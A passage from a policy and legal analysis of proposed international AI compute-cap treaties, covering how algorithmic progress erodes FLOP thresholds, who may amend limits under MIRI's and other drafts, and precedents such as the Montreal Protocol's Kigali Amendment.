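Some evidence also suggests that better methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments comparing the LSTM, an older neural network design, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to Epoch AI's account, the newer methods were 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the gain exceeds 20,000x, or about 2.2x a year. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of progress might come to only 20x, less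 than hardware improved over the same period. The switch to the transformer accounts for 72% (on a logarithmic scale) of the measured gain at 2023 levels of compute, and most of the rest comes from a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

If this is right, much of the apparently steady flow of inventions was really a couple of inventions producing larger gains as developers scaled up, and a cap would stop those gains from growing. A cap would also make new inventions harder to find. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most past innovations would not have happened if computing had stayed expensive, because researchers found them by trial and error and couldn't have afforded the trials.

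Neither point would reassure a drafter much. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the figure of 2.2x a year at 10^23 is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude, and a ban at 10^24 would still permit runs ten times larger than that. The experiments also left out gains from post-training and better data, and Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of the recent progress. A cap would probably slow the fall in required compute, but nobody has measured by how much, since nobody has ever imposed one.

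### Lower the number, restrict research or accept better models

The parties could keep lowering the threshold. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP training run costs about a million dollars, so at the same prices a 10^22 run costs about $10,000. A limit at that level would apply to many university groups and small companies. It would also equal the draft's monitored threshold, which MIRI set at 10^22 so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. To keep a monitored band of the same width below the ban, the parties would have to lower the monitored threshold to 10^20, which a single H100 running at half speed would reach in a little over two days.

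How far the compute limit has to fall also depends on the agreement's purpose. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence and expects that this leaves some room for AI more capable than today's, though it doesn't know how much. It notes that someone worried about jobs might want a limit so low that nobody ever trains a better model than the existing ones.

Models would continue to improve under a fixed compute limit. Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of the leading models has been rising by 0.55 units a year on their scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held constant, algorithmic progress alone would still add about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. At the central estimates, a fixed cap without limits on research would preserve slightly more than half of the recent pace of improvement. Progress would also start from a lower level if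 the cap were set below the compute used to train the largest existing models. A government that wants only a slowdown may accept this and keep the agreement narrow, but if a government believes some capability must never exist, a fixed cap would only delay it.

Scher and colleagues take the remaining option and restrict research. They call this "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that AI improves through both computing power and algorithms, so limiting only computing power would leave algorithmic progress unrestricted. If that progress stayed at a steady 3x a year, there would be plenty of warning that the agreement was becoming unstable. They worry more about sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress, and another invention of that size could make the thresholds ineffective before inspectors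 noticed. The limit would not cover a different approach to AI that needed little computing power.

Scher and colleagues propose a restriction that is narrower than a ban on AI research. Developers could still build systems for particular purposes, such as self-driving cars. For training runs above the monitored threshold, inspectors would check the code against a list of approved techniques, which would stop developers from using new methods and might expose forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

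Barnett thinks governments would need a restriction like this to restrain AI for more than a few months, but he acknowledges that it would be hard to verify. Researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. A state that won't admit inspectors to its military data centres may not admit them to a classified research programme either, and its rivals would worry about such a programme whether or not it existed. The plan would also lose much of its value if AI systems could do the research themselves, because interviewing a few thousand people would then reveal little. MIRI notes that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, within the period the table above covers.

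Of the three options, restricting research goes furthest beyond a narrow agreement because it applies to what people may investigate and publish, while a lower threshold is still a rule about large computers. Supporters of a research restriction can fairly say that it belongs in the first text, where states can see and refuse it. If drafters leave it out to make the agreement easier to sign, the parties may face a request for it later, after they have come to depend on the compute limit.

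### The objection from surveillance

A falling limit has no obvious lower end. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and a hundred in a few years, it may eventually take one, and many people own a computer with a graphics chip. To enforce the limit, a government would then have to monitor ordinary computers. Critics can therefore say that a treaty that starts with a few dozen data centres commits its supporters, if they are consistent, to mass surveillance. Of all the arguments that a training limit will creep, this one depends least on politics, because it requires only continued algorithmic progress and a refusal to give up the goal.

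Scher and colleagues accept most of this. They say that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable anyway. Barnett also says that limits on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough. To stop the trend, Scher and colleagues propose that governments restrict research that reduces the compute needed for training, so that the threshold can stay high enough for everybody else's computers to remain private.

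Forbidding research would help, but it replaces one kind of surveillance with another that affects far fewer people and intrudes further into their work and conversations. It also has to succeed almost completely, because Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. If forbidden research leaks, the parties again have to choose between smaller clusters and a weaker limit, this time from a lower starting point. Even good enforcement would probably only slow the trend.

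Many supporters of a cap want it to give researchers time to learn how to make advanced AI safe, and expect governments to lift it after that. How much surveillance the cap leads to then depends on how long the research takes. A threefold drop each year reduces the compute needed about 240-fold in five years and almost 60,000-fold in ten. The objection is weak against a five-year agreement that starts with a generous margin, but strong against one that lasts for decades, which Scher and colleagues say might be necessary.

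### Reasoning, post-training and distillation

A limit on training compute also misses improvements that come from using more compute for inference. Since 2024, developers have made models more capable by letting them work longer on each question. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that most regulation of advanced AI assumes that larger pre-training runs drive progress, and that reasoning models undermine this assumption. If capability comes from other sources, more companies can reach the frontier, and regulators can no longer find them by looking for the largest training runs.

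When Caputo wrote in January 2025, several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large training runs, and he left open whether scaling was ending. Training compute for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so developers are still scaling it up. But Epoch AI observes that capabilities have also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which supports Caputo's narrower point that capabilities and training compute need not rise together.

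An agreement could respond by monitoring inference. Barnett thinks this may widen the agreement less than it seems to, because a dangerous amount of reasoning might need so many chips that only facilities already under inspection could supply it. That depends on how much the dangerous task costs. MIRI cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks at an average cost of about $24 each. At that price, a limit on the amount of inference would not stop such attacks, and inspectors would have to check what people were using the models for.

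A limit that covered only new models would let developers keep improving old ones, so the MIRI draft also forbids more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training on any model that predates the agreement. Sixteen H100s at half speed could do that much in about five months. What happens inside small clusters, where inspectors don't go, therefore matters even more for this rule than for the main ban. The draft doesn't count techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as better prompts.

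Distillation is harder to fit into a compute limit. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took about 3% of the compute. At that ratio, a distilled copy of a model trained on 10^24 FLOP would take 3×10^22 FLOP. It would need approval under the MIRI draft but would be far below the threshold for the ban. Regulators could add the larger model's compute to the copy's total, but they would have to know which model produced the training data, and developers often don't disclose that. Ho and colleagues found that public information isn't enough to determine whether many existing models are distilled. Regulators could also restrict the use of large models to generate training data, but that would be a restriction on inference.

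When training a system takes less compute, the parties can lower the agreement's compute threshold, but these three routes require a different kind of change. To cover reasoning or distillation, the parties have to redefine the regulated activity.

### Thresholds already in law

Measurements can show how quickly a fixed compute limit goes out of date, but not whether governments will respond. Domestic laws offer a little evidence on that, because legislators and officials have been writing compute thresholds into them since 2023.

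The European Union's threshold for a legal presumption of systemic risk has stayed at 10^25 FLOP, while faster chips and bigger budgets have raised the number of models above it to about 30. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will use about 3,000 times as much compute by 2030, and 10^25 FLOP will be a tiny fraction of what the leading developers use.

A model far more capable than the first one to cross the threshold can now fall below it and avoid the presumption. GPT-4 is above the threshold and scores 21.5 on the index that MIRI used. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scores almost 66 but is below the threshold, at an estimated 3.8×10^24 FLOP of mostly pre-training compute. The Act partly allows for this. According to Caputo, the European Commission can also classify a model by its evaluated capabilities, and must keep the criteria up to date. He expects the threshold to matter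 more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because officials with limited resources need a simple way to decide which models to examine.

If the Commission raised the threshold to concentrate on the largest developers, it would stop covering models whose capabilities have grown since the law was written. If it lowered the threshold to track capability, it would bring in many smaller developers. An AI treaty with a fixed compute threshold would face the same conflict, but its threshold would ban models rather than only add duties for their developers.

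California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It counts fine-tuning toward the total, so it includes some post-training compute that a limit on pre-training alone would miss. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 by early 2026, and the law's coverage should grow in the same way as the EU's.

In the United States, federal coverage shrank. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The threshold was 10^26 FLOP for models, with a separate one for large data centres. The order's drafters expected these numbers to become outdated and left it to the Secretary of Commerce to replace them. But President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day in office in January 2025, just as the largest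 models were approaching or passing the model threshold.

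## Treaty texts: who has the power to widen the scope

A single official could replace the number in President Biden's order, and a president could revoke the order altogether. Changing a treaty normally takes more than one government. The treaty's text determines how many must agree, and general treaty law applies if the text has no rule.

### The default: no change without consent

Most of the relevant law is in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. China is a party to it. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Articles 39 to 41 apply the same principle to later changes. The parties may amend a treaty by agreement, and every party has a right to take part in the negotiations, but the amendment does not bind a party that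 refuses it. A state that joins afterwards accepts the amended version unless it says otherwise. A government that waits to see how a treaty develops may therefore take on more obligations than the original parties did.

Some of the parties may also adopt stricter rules among themselves, as long as the treaty doesn't forbid it and they leave its purpose and the other parties' rights intact. For example, if a treaty guaranteed all its members access to AI chips, a smaller group could agree to restrict inference but could not use that side agreement to deny chips to members outside it.

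Drafters can replace these defaults. Suppose thirty states ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and twenty-nine want to lower the limit to 10^23. The table shows how four procedures would affect the reluctant state.

| Procedure | How the limit changes | The state that refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amendment | It falls for the states that ratify the change | Keeps 10^24 |
| Adjustment | A majority or a treaty body lowers it for everyone | Has to apply 10^23 or leave |
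| Opt-out | It falls for every state that does not object by a deadline | Keeps 10^24 if it objects in time |
| Separate protocol | The treaty stays as it is, and a new treaty sets 10^23 | Keeps 10^24 and stays outside the new treaty |

Amendment and protocol protect consent best, so they give a holdout a lot of power. If developers could move to the lone holdout among thirty states and train there at 10^24, the other twenty-nine might refuse to go ahead without it. An opt-out protects consent somewhat less, because a government that objects has to notice the proposal, understand it and object publicly before the deadline. A small foreign ministry with no AI specialists could easily miss the deadline. Drafters can also combine procedures, as in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which uses adjustments to change the numbers and amendments to add new substances. An AI treaty on that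 model might let a majority lower the compute threshold but not extend the treaty to inference.

### Widening without a vote

A treaty's scope can also change without any change to its text. Under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning, and of later practice that shows such an agreement. If inspectors counted fine-tuning toward a limit on "training" for five years and no government protested, a court could conclude that the parties agree that fine-tuning is training. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that silence can amount to acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction, so a government that dislikes a practice should say so early and in writing. But the Commission also presumed that parties use practice to interpret a treaty, not to amend it. Practice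 could therefore settle what "training" means, but would be unlikely to lower a numerical threshold from 10^24 to 10^23.

General words can acquire a wider meaning even without such practice. In *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2009), the International Court of Justice interpreted an 1858 treaty that gave Costa Rica free navigation on the San Juan River for purposes of commerce. Nicaragua argued that this covered trade in goods but not carrying tourists. The Court disagreed. It reasoned that parties who use a generic term in a treaty of unlimited duration must have known that its meaning was likely to change, and should be presumed to have intended the treaty to follow that change. It therefore gave "commerce" its present meaning, which includes carrying passengers for payment. The Court did not, however, grant Costa Rica a right to use the river to supply its police posts.

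The words around a number such as 10^24 might change their meaning in this way, even though the number itself does not. The MIRI draft is of unlimited duration, and its definition of AI is very generic: a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action. Scher and colleagues concede that the definition may be too broad and would need refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers. But they want it to cover more than today's language models, because a narrow definition would encourage researchers to find a route to superintelligence that the treaty did not mention. Under the Court's reasoning, a state that signed such a text could not count on "artificial intelligence" keeping the meaning it had at signing.

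### Who controls the limits in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues wrote out their agreement article by article, which lets readers see who controls each limit. No government has negotiated the text, so it is evidence of how its drafters would distribute power but not of how governments would use it. The drafters expect that in practice several agreements would cover these issues, as with nuclear weapons.

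An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs the agreement and decides by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council tracks chips, checks training runs and proposes changes to technical rules. The Council appoints the Technical Body's head, the Director-General, for four years. Either government can veto the Technical Body's decisions.

If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the cluster size that requires monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either government can block approval. Article III leaves it unclear whether one government could cancel the change sooner, and whether the Director-General could reissue it after it lapsed. Dismissing a Director-General who abused the power would probably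 require both governments to agree, since the Council acts only by consensus.

Many other limits can move as well:

| What can change | Who decides |
| --- | --- |
| Approval of a single training run above 10^22 FLOP | An American and a Chinese inspector, who must both agree |
| The list of permitted training techniques | The Technical Body, subject to either government's veto |
| Permitted speed, precision and networking of chips in monitored facilities | The Technical Body, subject to either government's veto |
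| A ceiling on yearly production of AI chips | The Council |
| The number of surprise inspections per country, at first no more than 20 a year | The Council |
| Any article of the agreement | The Council |

The inspectors' power could matter most in the short run, because using it requires no change to any rule. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP is legal if the inspectors approve it, but Article IV does not require them to give a reason for refusing. If either inspector refused every application from a country, the ban there would in effect begin at 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the limit in the text. The United States and China could retaliate against each other for unreasonable refusals, but other countries could not, because they would have no inspector of their own.

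The definitions also leave the scope open. "Dangerous AI activities" are those that substantially increase the risk of superintelligence, and under Article II their full scope "may be elaborated and modified" as the agreement operates. Broadening the definition would also broaden the grounds for surprise inspections, which credible information about dangerous AI activities can trigger. The text is inconsistent about who can change the research limits. The Director-General may change them in an emergency. The article that contains them says the Technical Body may modify them, but that article is missing from the list of those the Technical Body can ordinarily adjust. A government resisting a wider research ban could argue that the change requires an amendment, but it would gain little because the Council also controls amendments.

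### A party without a seat on the Council

Changing a technical number in this draft also changes what may count as grounds for using force. Suppose Brazil joins, and a Brazilian company is halfway through an approved run of 5×10^23 FLOP when the Director-General lowers the ban to 10^23. The company has to stop. If it continues, it exceeds the limits without authorisation, which creates a presumption under Article II that it is trying to build superintelligence. Under Article XII, credible evidence of activities aimed at superintelligence can justify "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort.

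Brazil could complain, but the Council would hear the complaint, and the article on disputes does not provide for an outside court. Brazil could also attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, which the Council would have to consider but could reject. When the Council amends the agreement, it must send every party an explanation, but the amendment takes effect once the Council's own members agree. Scher and colleagues describe major revisions as requiring "substantial support from the parties", but their Article XIV requires none from outside the Council. This reverses the Vienna Convention's default. By joining, Brazil would consent in advance to whatever amendments the United States and China later agreed on.

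Withdrawal offers little relief from a new limit. A party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a standard formula in arms control. It must give 12 months' notice, and the new limit applies in the meantime. Before leaving, it must surrender or disable every cluster above 16 H100s, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment. As a non-party, it can then buy AI chips from members only by special permission, and it remains exposed to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond what they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. They want them because a country that left to race for superintelligence might lead others to follow. For a country with large data centres, leaving may well be worse than obeying the new limit.

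The best protection for a country like Brazil would be the rivalry between the Council's two members. A permanent change requires both to agree, so Brazil has to persuade only one to object. This works better for changes that would hurt American or Chinese companies than for changes where both governments gain from restricting everybody else, such as a limit on how many chips other countries may hold.

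The drafters argue that a small Council can respond faster because fewer parties have to approve a change. They also think that the United States and China would dominate any AI agreement, whatever its terms. But they leave room for more members and expect states to bargain over seats. A country that makes something indispensable, such as the Dutch machines used to print advanced chips, could demand a seat as a condition of joining. It should do this before signing, because afterwards the existing members would decide whether to give it one.

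Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, the agreement cannot oblige a non-party to do anything. The draft nevertheless puts pressure on non-parties by cutting off their supply of chips and treating them as possible targets of Protective Actions. It cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, though lawyers dispute how far that right covers a threat that has not yet appeared. An agreement among other states could not settle that question for a country that never signed it.

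### Clauses that narrow the scope

Article IV also lets the Technical Body make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the Director-General considers safe, subject to either Council member's veto. An exception may permit a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption that smaller monitored runs will be approved. The research limits already do not apply to special-purpose systems, and military and intelligence data centres may get less intrusive inspections.

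These exemptions could keep the agreement narrow even if the threshold fell a long way. A limit of 10^22 would be much less burdensome if hospitals and carmakers were exempt. But the same people control the exemptions and the limits. The Council could use an exemption to reward an ally or persuade a state to drop an objection, and a state that has one has a reason not to offend the Council. An exemption written into the articles is safer than one the Technical Body grants later, though under this draft the Council could still amend it.

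### How other drafts assign the same powers

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) starts from the same ban at 10^24 FLOP, with regulation from 10^21, but its short text leaves much more to later decisions. The parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which the treaty describes as imperfect proxies "that will be updated over time". The treaty has no voting rule, no procedure for objections and no article on amendment, so the Vienna Convention's default would apply. A lower threshold would bind only the parties that accepted it, unless the parties agreed on a different rule.

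The treaty also commits states to negotiate in good faith on an international agency that would adjust the thresholds. A state could sign believing that it had a veto over every new threshold and then come under pressure to hand that veto to the agency. It would have to negotiate, but it wouldn't have to accept any particular design.

Two other promises go beyond training. The parties undertake to negotiate in good faith on ending an AI arms race, and to cooperate on distributing the benefits of safe AI around the world. The arms-race clause follows the wording of Article VI of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice read that article as a duty to conclude, not merely hold, negotiations on nuclear disarmament. A government that signs Miotti's clause should expect others to cite that opinion. If the talks succeed and each state ratifies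 the result, the scope widens by agreement, as openly set out in the first treaty.

The ban is already wider than the word "cap" suggests. It covers the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above the threshold, with no exception for existing models. Governments would therefore have to remove models already in use as well as limit future training. The treaty separately forbids human-level AI and "other forms of highly dangerous" systems, however little compute they need. In the San Juan case, the Court allowed the meaning of general words like these to change.

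The unit of measurement also affects the scope, so two treaties that both set a limit of 10^24 FLOP may forbid different training runs. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now commonly train large models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so the limit, read literally, would miss most of the computation it was meant to cover. If the parties counted every operation regardless of format, they would be using interpretation to widen the scope beyond the literal text, though surely in line with its purpose. The MIRI draft avoids the problem by counting either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

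Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty in which AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the compute threshold, decide how to calculate it and add other measures if compute proved inadequate. Crossing the threshold would trigger audits, and states would have to pause development only if the institutes judged the risk unacceptable. Lowering the threshold would therefore hurt a reluctant state less than under MIRI's draft, because it would subject many more developers to audits but not to an automatic ban.

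The recommendations include no procedure for settling disagreements among the institutes or for a government to appeal. Membership would also be awkward. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had such institutes. China had no official one, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. Unless China had a recognised place in the network, a body made up mostly of American allies would be setting limits for Chinese companies.

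*A Narrow Path* starts with a much higher ban, at 10^27 FLOP, but the measure itself might change. As Scholefield and colleagues report, it uses compute rather than parameter count because compute is easier to monitor, and it leaves measures based on training data for future work. Adding a data measure to a treaty would bring in developers who had stayed under the compute limit, so states should treat a new measure as a new obligation, not a technical correction.

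The main differences between the three texts with enough detail to compare are these:

| Draft | Who changes the number | Protection for a state that objects | Duty to negotiate further |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | The Director-General for thirty days, then the Council | A veto for Council members only | None, but a review conference every three years |
| Miotti | The parties, and later perhaps an agency | The Vienna Convention's default, until an agency takes over | On an agency and on an arms race |
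| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes | None specified | None specified |

A framework convention would separate the steps more clearly, because states would first agree on general aims and institutions, then negotiate detailed obligations in protocols that each of them could accept or refuse. Scholefield and colleagues cite the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who favour this form for AI but worry that it could become too broad. They suggest listing the possible protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating them. Another framework proposal, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, lists nine. A cautious government can see from such a list what it may face, but advocates of a wider regime can also use the list as an agenda to hold it to. States remain free to refuse a protocol as long as the original convention doesn't penalise them for doing so.

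### Relaxing, expiring and leaving

An agreement also needs rules for loosening or ending its limits. Finke distinguishes conditions for raising the compute limit (relaxation conditions) from conditions for ending the agreement permanently (termination conditions). He examined eight earlier treaty regimes, including the START treaty on nuclear arms, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement on climate. None specifies an achievement that would end the whole treaty. Their exit provisions are mainly for states that want to leave before the treaty has reached its goal.

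MIRI's articles don't include conditions for relaxing the limits either. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest several, including years of success in making AI systems pursue their developers' intended goals, but leave the details open. Since the agreement has no end date and the Council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place for everyone. The drafters regard this as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the rules. For a country without a seat, these vetoes might prevent a stricter limit, but they could also keep a limit in force after it no longer served a purpose.

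A good relaxation condition is hard to write. Finke wants one that tracks the real danger, that all sides can verify and that leaves states enough control over their own affairs, preferably with a successful precedent. These aims conflict. Anyone can verify that five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is more relevant, but governments would argue about how much was enough. Some conditions also invite manipulation. If the limit could rise only after a period without serious AI incidents, somebody who wanted to keep it could cause an incident. If it could rise only after a particular state had joined an international AI project, that state could refuse to join.

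Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The compute limit would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. This gives a reluctant government far more protection than MIRI's draft does, because the restrictions cannot continue indefinitely unless it agrees again. Finke mentions a variation in which only some signatories would have to approve the next phase, which would bring back the problem of the party without a seat.

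An expiry date can create pressure to widen an agreement's scope. Developers who expected the limit to end could spend the final years preparing to train much larger models, and Finke warns that the parties might have to amend the restrictions to cover such preparations. A rule on training could then be extended to building data centres shortly before it was due to expire.

Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, compared with six in Miotti's draft and twelve in MIRI's. He imagines that a country outside the agreement that had been far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The signatories would need time to respond before it catches up, and the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. A four-month notice period would be short but not exceptionally so, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements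 in a study he cites. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

Omitting an exit clause would make a treaty much harder to leave. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, which Finke quotes, a party to a treaty with no exit clause generally cannot withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Article 62 allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state could hardly use Article 62 to leave Miotti's treaty on the grounds that cheaper training had brought its universities under the ban, because the treaty explains that its threshold must fall as dangerous systems come to need less compute.

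### Speed against consent

Procedures that protect the parties' consent are slow, and the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. At a rate of tenfold a year, it would fall by a factor of ten between two of Miotti's yearly conferences, but only by a factor of about 1.2 during the thirty days of a Director-General's emergency order. This is the best argument for MIRI's design, and it holds even if nobody wants more power. If the parties insist on ratifying every new compute threshold, the limit may no longer restrict the capabilities it was meant to.

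Drafters could reduce the conflict by setting a floor below which a technical body could not lower the threshold on its own. The body might be free to lower it from 10^24 to 10^22, for example, but any further reduction would require every party's agreement. At the same rate, the threshold would reach that floor in two years. A state would know when it signed how strict the threshold could become in that time without its agreement. Neither MIRI's draft nor Miotti's has such a floor.

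The parties could also time changes to allow for exit. If a lower limit took effect four months after the decision, and a party could withdraw on four months' notice without surrendering its chips, no state would have to apply a limit it had refused. The compute needed would fall by a factor of about 2.2 during the delay, so the parties could set the original threshold that much lower to compensate. If progress is steady, this modest reduction would be enough to allow a real right of refusal. It would not cover a sudden advance on the scale of the transformer, which brought an estimated sevenfold saving. For that, the parties would need either a much larger margin from the start or someone with the power to act before they had all agreed.

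## Case histories: treaties that widened and treaties that did not

The parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, can lower a limit for everyone without waiting for each government to ratify the change. They have done so repeatedly since 1990, and in 2016 they extended the treaty to a class of chemicals that does not destroy ozone. Attempts to widen the treaties on nuclear tests, whaling and chemical weapons went differently. None of these treaties regulates anything much like AI, but in each case some governments came to think the first limit was too narrow, and the rest had to decide whether to agree.

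### The Montreal Protocol: from eight chemicals to a climate measure

The 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* covered five CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. These gases carry chlorine and bromine into the upper atmosphere, where they destroy ozone. Parties had to cut their use of the CFCs in steps to half the 1986 level. A two-thirds majority of the parties could cancel the last cut, provided that they also accounted for two-thirds of consumption. A government that doubted the science could therefore sign in the hope that the parties would cancel the last cut.

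British researchers had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and by 1988 an international panel had attributed it to CFCs. Halving CFC use would still have let chlorine build up. The parties therefore wanted deeper cuts and a longer list of chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol has a separate procedure for each kind of change.

Under the Montreal Protocol, deeper cuts in chemicals already on the list are adjustments. The consolidated text from METI, Japan's trade ministry, requires the secretariat to circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting on it. The parties try to reach consensus but, as a last resort, can decide by a two-thirds majority vote. The International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* reproduces the rule that the result binds every party, normally six months after the formal notice. In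 November 1992, for example, the parties meeting in Copenhagen agreed on faster cuts, which bound all of them from 22 September 1993. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* prints the new numbers and omits the 1987 text they replaced.

On paper, a state worried about scope creep should fear this kind of power most, but the parties have made every adjustment by consensus. In 1987 the two-thirds majority needed for a vote had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which favoured the big users. A 1990 amendment, which UNEP (the UN Environment Programme) publishes, replaced that condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest, so developing countries voting together could block any tightening. The London meeting that adopted the amendment also set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs.

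Adding a new class of chemicals to the Protocol takes an amendment, and the amendments of the 1990s added more ozone-destroying chemicals, such as the pesticide methyl bromide. The dispute about purpose began with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not destroy ozone, but many of which are powerful greenhouse gases. UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft review of the 2016 change, reports that HFC use was then growing by 10 to 15% a year, mostly because manufacturers needed replacements for the chemicals the Protocol was phasing out.

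India objected that this other problem was outside the treaty's scope. On the opening day of a meeting in October 2013, its delegation asked the chair to delete HFCs from the agenda. Radhakrishnan (2013) reported in *Montreal Protocol* that the head of delegation, A. Duraisamy, called the Protocol "a specific treaty for phasing out production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances". He was making a pure scope-creep objection, that the parties had joined for a different purpose, and it did not require him to claim that HFCs were harmless.

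India had by then led the Gulf states in blocking discussion of HFCs at six conferences, according to Eco-Business' *India tight-lipped on the issue of hydrofluorocarbons*. The Gulf states made the more practical objection that there were no alternatives to HFCs. Down To Earth's *No consensus on HFCs at Montreal Protocol meet* describes a later round in which opponents again raised cost and the legal mandate, while China waited for others to object and then reminded the meeting that decisions needed everyone's consent.

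For years the opponents stopped the parties from forming a contact group, which must discuss a proposal before the parties can adopt it. Down To Earth's *No decision taken on setting up contact group* reports that at one meeting supporters got around this by raising parts of the HFC question in groups convened on other subjects, where they won agreement on an extra workshop. A state that relies on a procedural veto therefore has to watch for the issue under every agenda item.

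India's position changed after it and the United States issued a joint statement agreeing to discuss HFCs under the Protocol. In April 2015 India submitted its own phase-down proposal. According to the Shakti Foundation, an Indian energy policy group, India wanted developing countries to freeze their HFC use in 2031, measured against a baseline of 2028 to 2030. A later baseline lets a growing industry expand more before the limit applies.

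The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment on 15 October 2016, after seven years of negotiation. Most developing countries had to freeze their use of hydrofluorocarbons by 2024. Ten hot countries in the Middle East and South Asia got until 2028, with a baseline of 2024 to 2026 and possible exemptions. India, one of the ten, had asked for later dates but accepted these.

Supporters still had to answer the objection about purpose. UNEP says they relied on the Protocol's parent treaty, the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which obliges parties to protect health and the environment, including from changes in climate that affect the ozone layer. This is a rather roundabout way to justify regulating refrigerants for warming the planet. But supporters didn't have to persuade a court, because each government could decide for itself whether to ratify.

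Money and substitutes probably did more. Replacements for HFCs existed for many uses, though some worked less well in very hot places, which is why those places got later deadlines. The Protocol's Multilateral Fund spent $18.7 million on preparing 141 developing countries and has approved $171.8 million for the first stage of phase-down plans in 91 of them, an average of only about $1.9 million per country. Governments already knew the fund and the national ozone offices from the CFC phase-out, so the next step cost little, much as in Volokh's example of the police cameras.

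By July 2026, 173 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment. The other 25 have no duty to cut HFCs, so this is agreed widening by the definition used here. Staying out will restrict their trade from 2033, when parties to the amendment must stop trading HFCs with countries outside it. The amendment's text, which the Government of Canada publishes, extends the adjustment procedure to HFCs, including the figures for how strongly each gas warms the climate. The parties can therefore tighten the HFC limits without asking states to ratify again.

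The Protocol has also widened through its budget. Energy efficiency became a regular item at meetings after Kigali, although no party has a binding duty to improve it. The Fund has since set aside $160 million in three tranches for more efficient cooling equipment, and governments that would have opposed a binding duty had little reason to object to the funding.

### Nuclear tests: a gap that everyone could see

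The nuclear powers knew from the start that the 1963 test ban was incomplete. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in 1958 on banning all tests, could not agree on inspections, and settled for banning the tests that each could monitor with its own instruments. The treaty's preamble, in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty*, commits them to keep negotiating toward an end to all test explosions "for all time".

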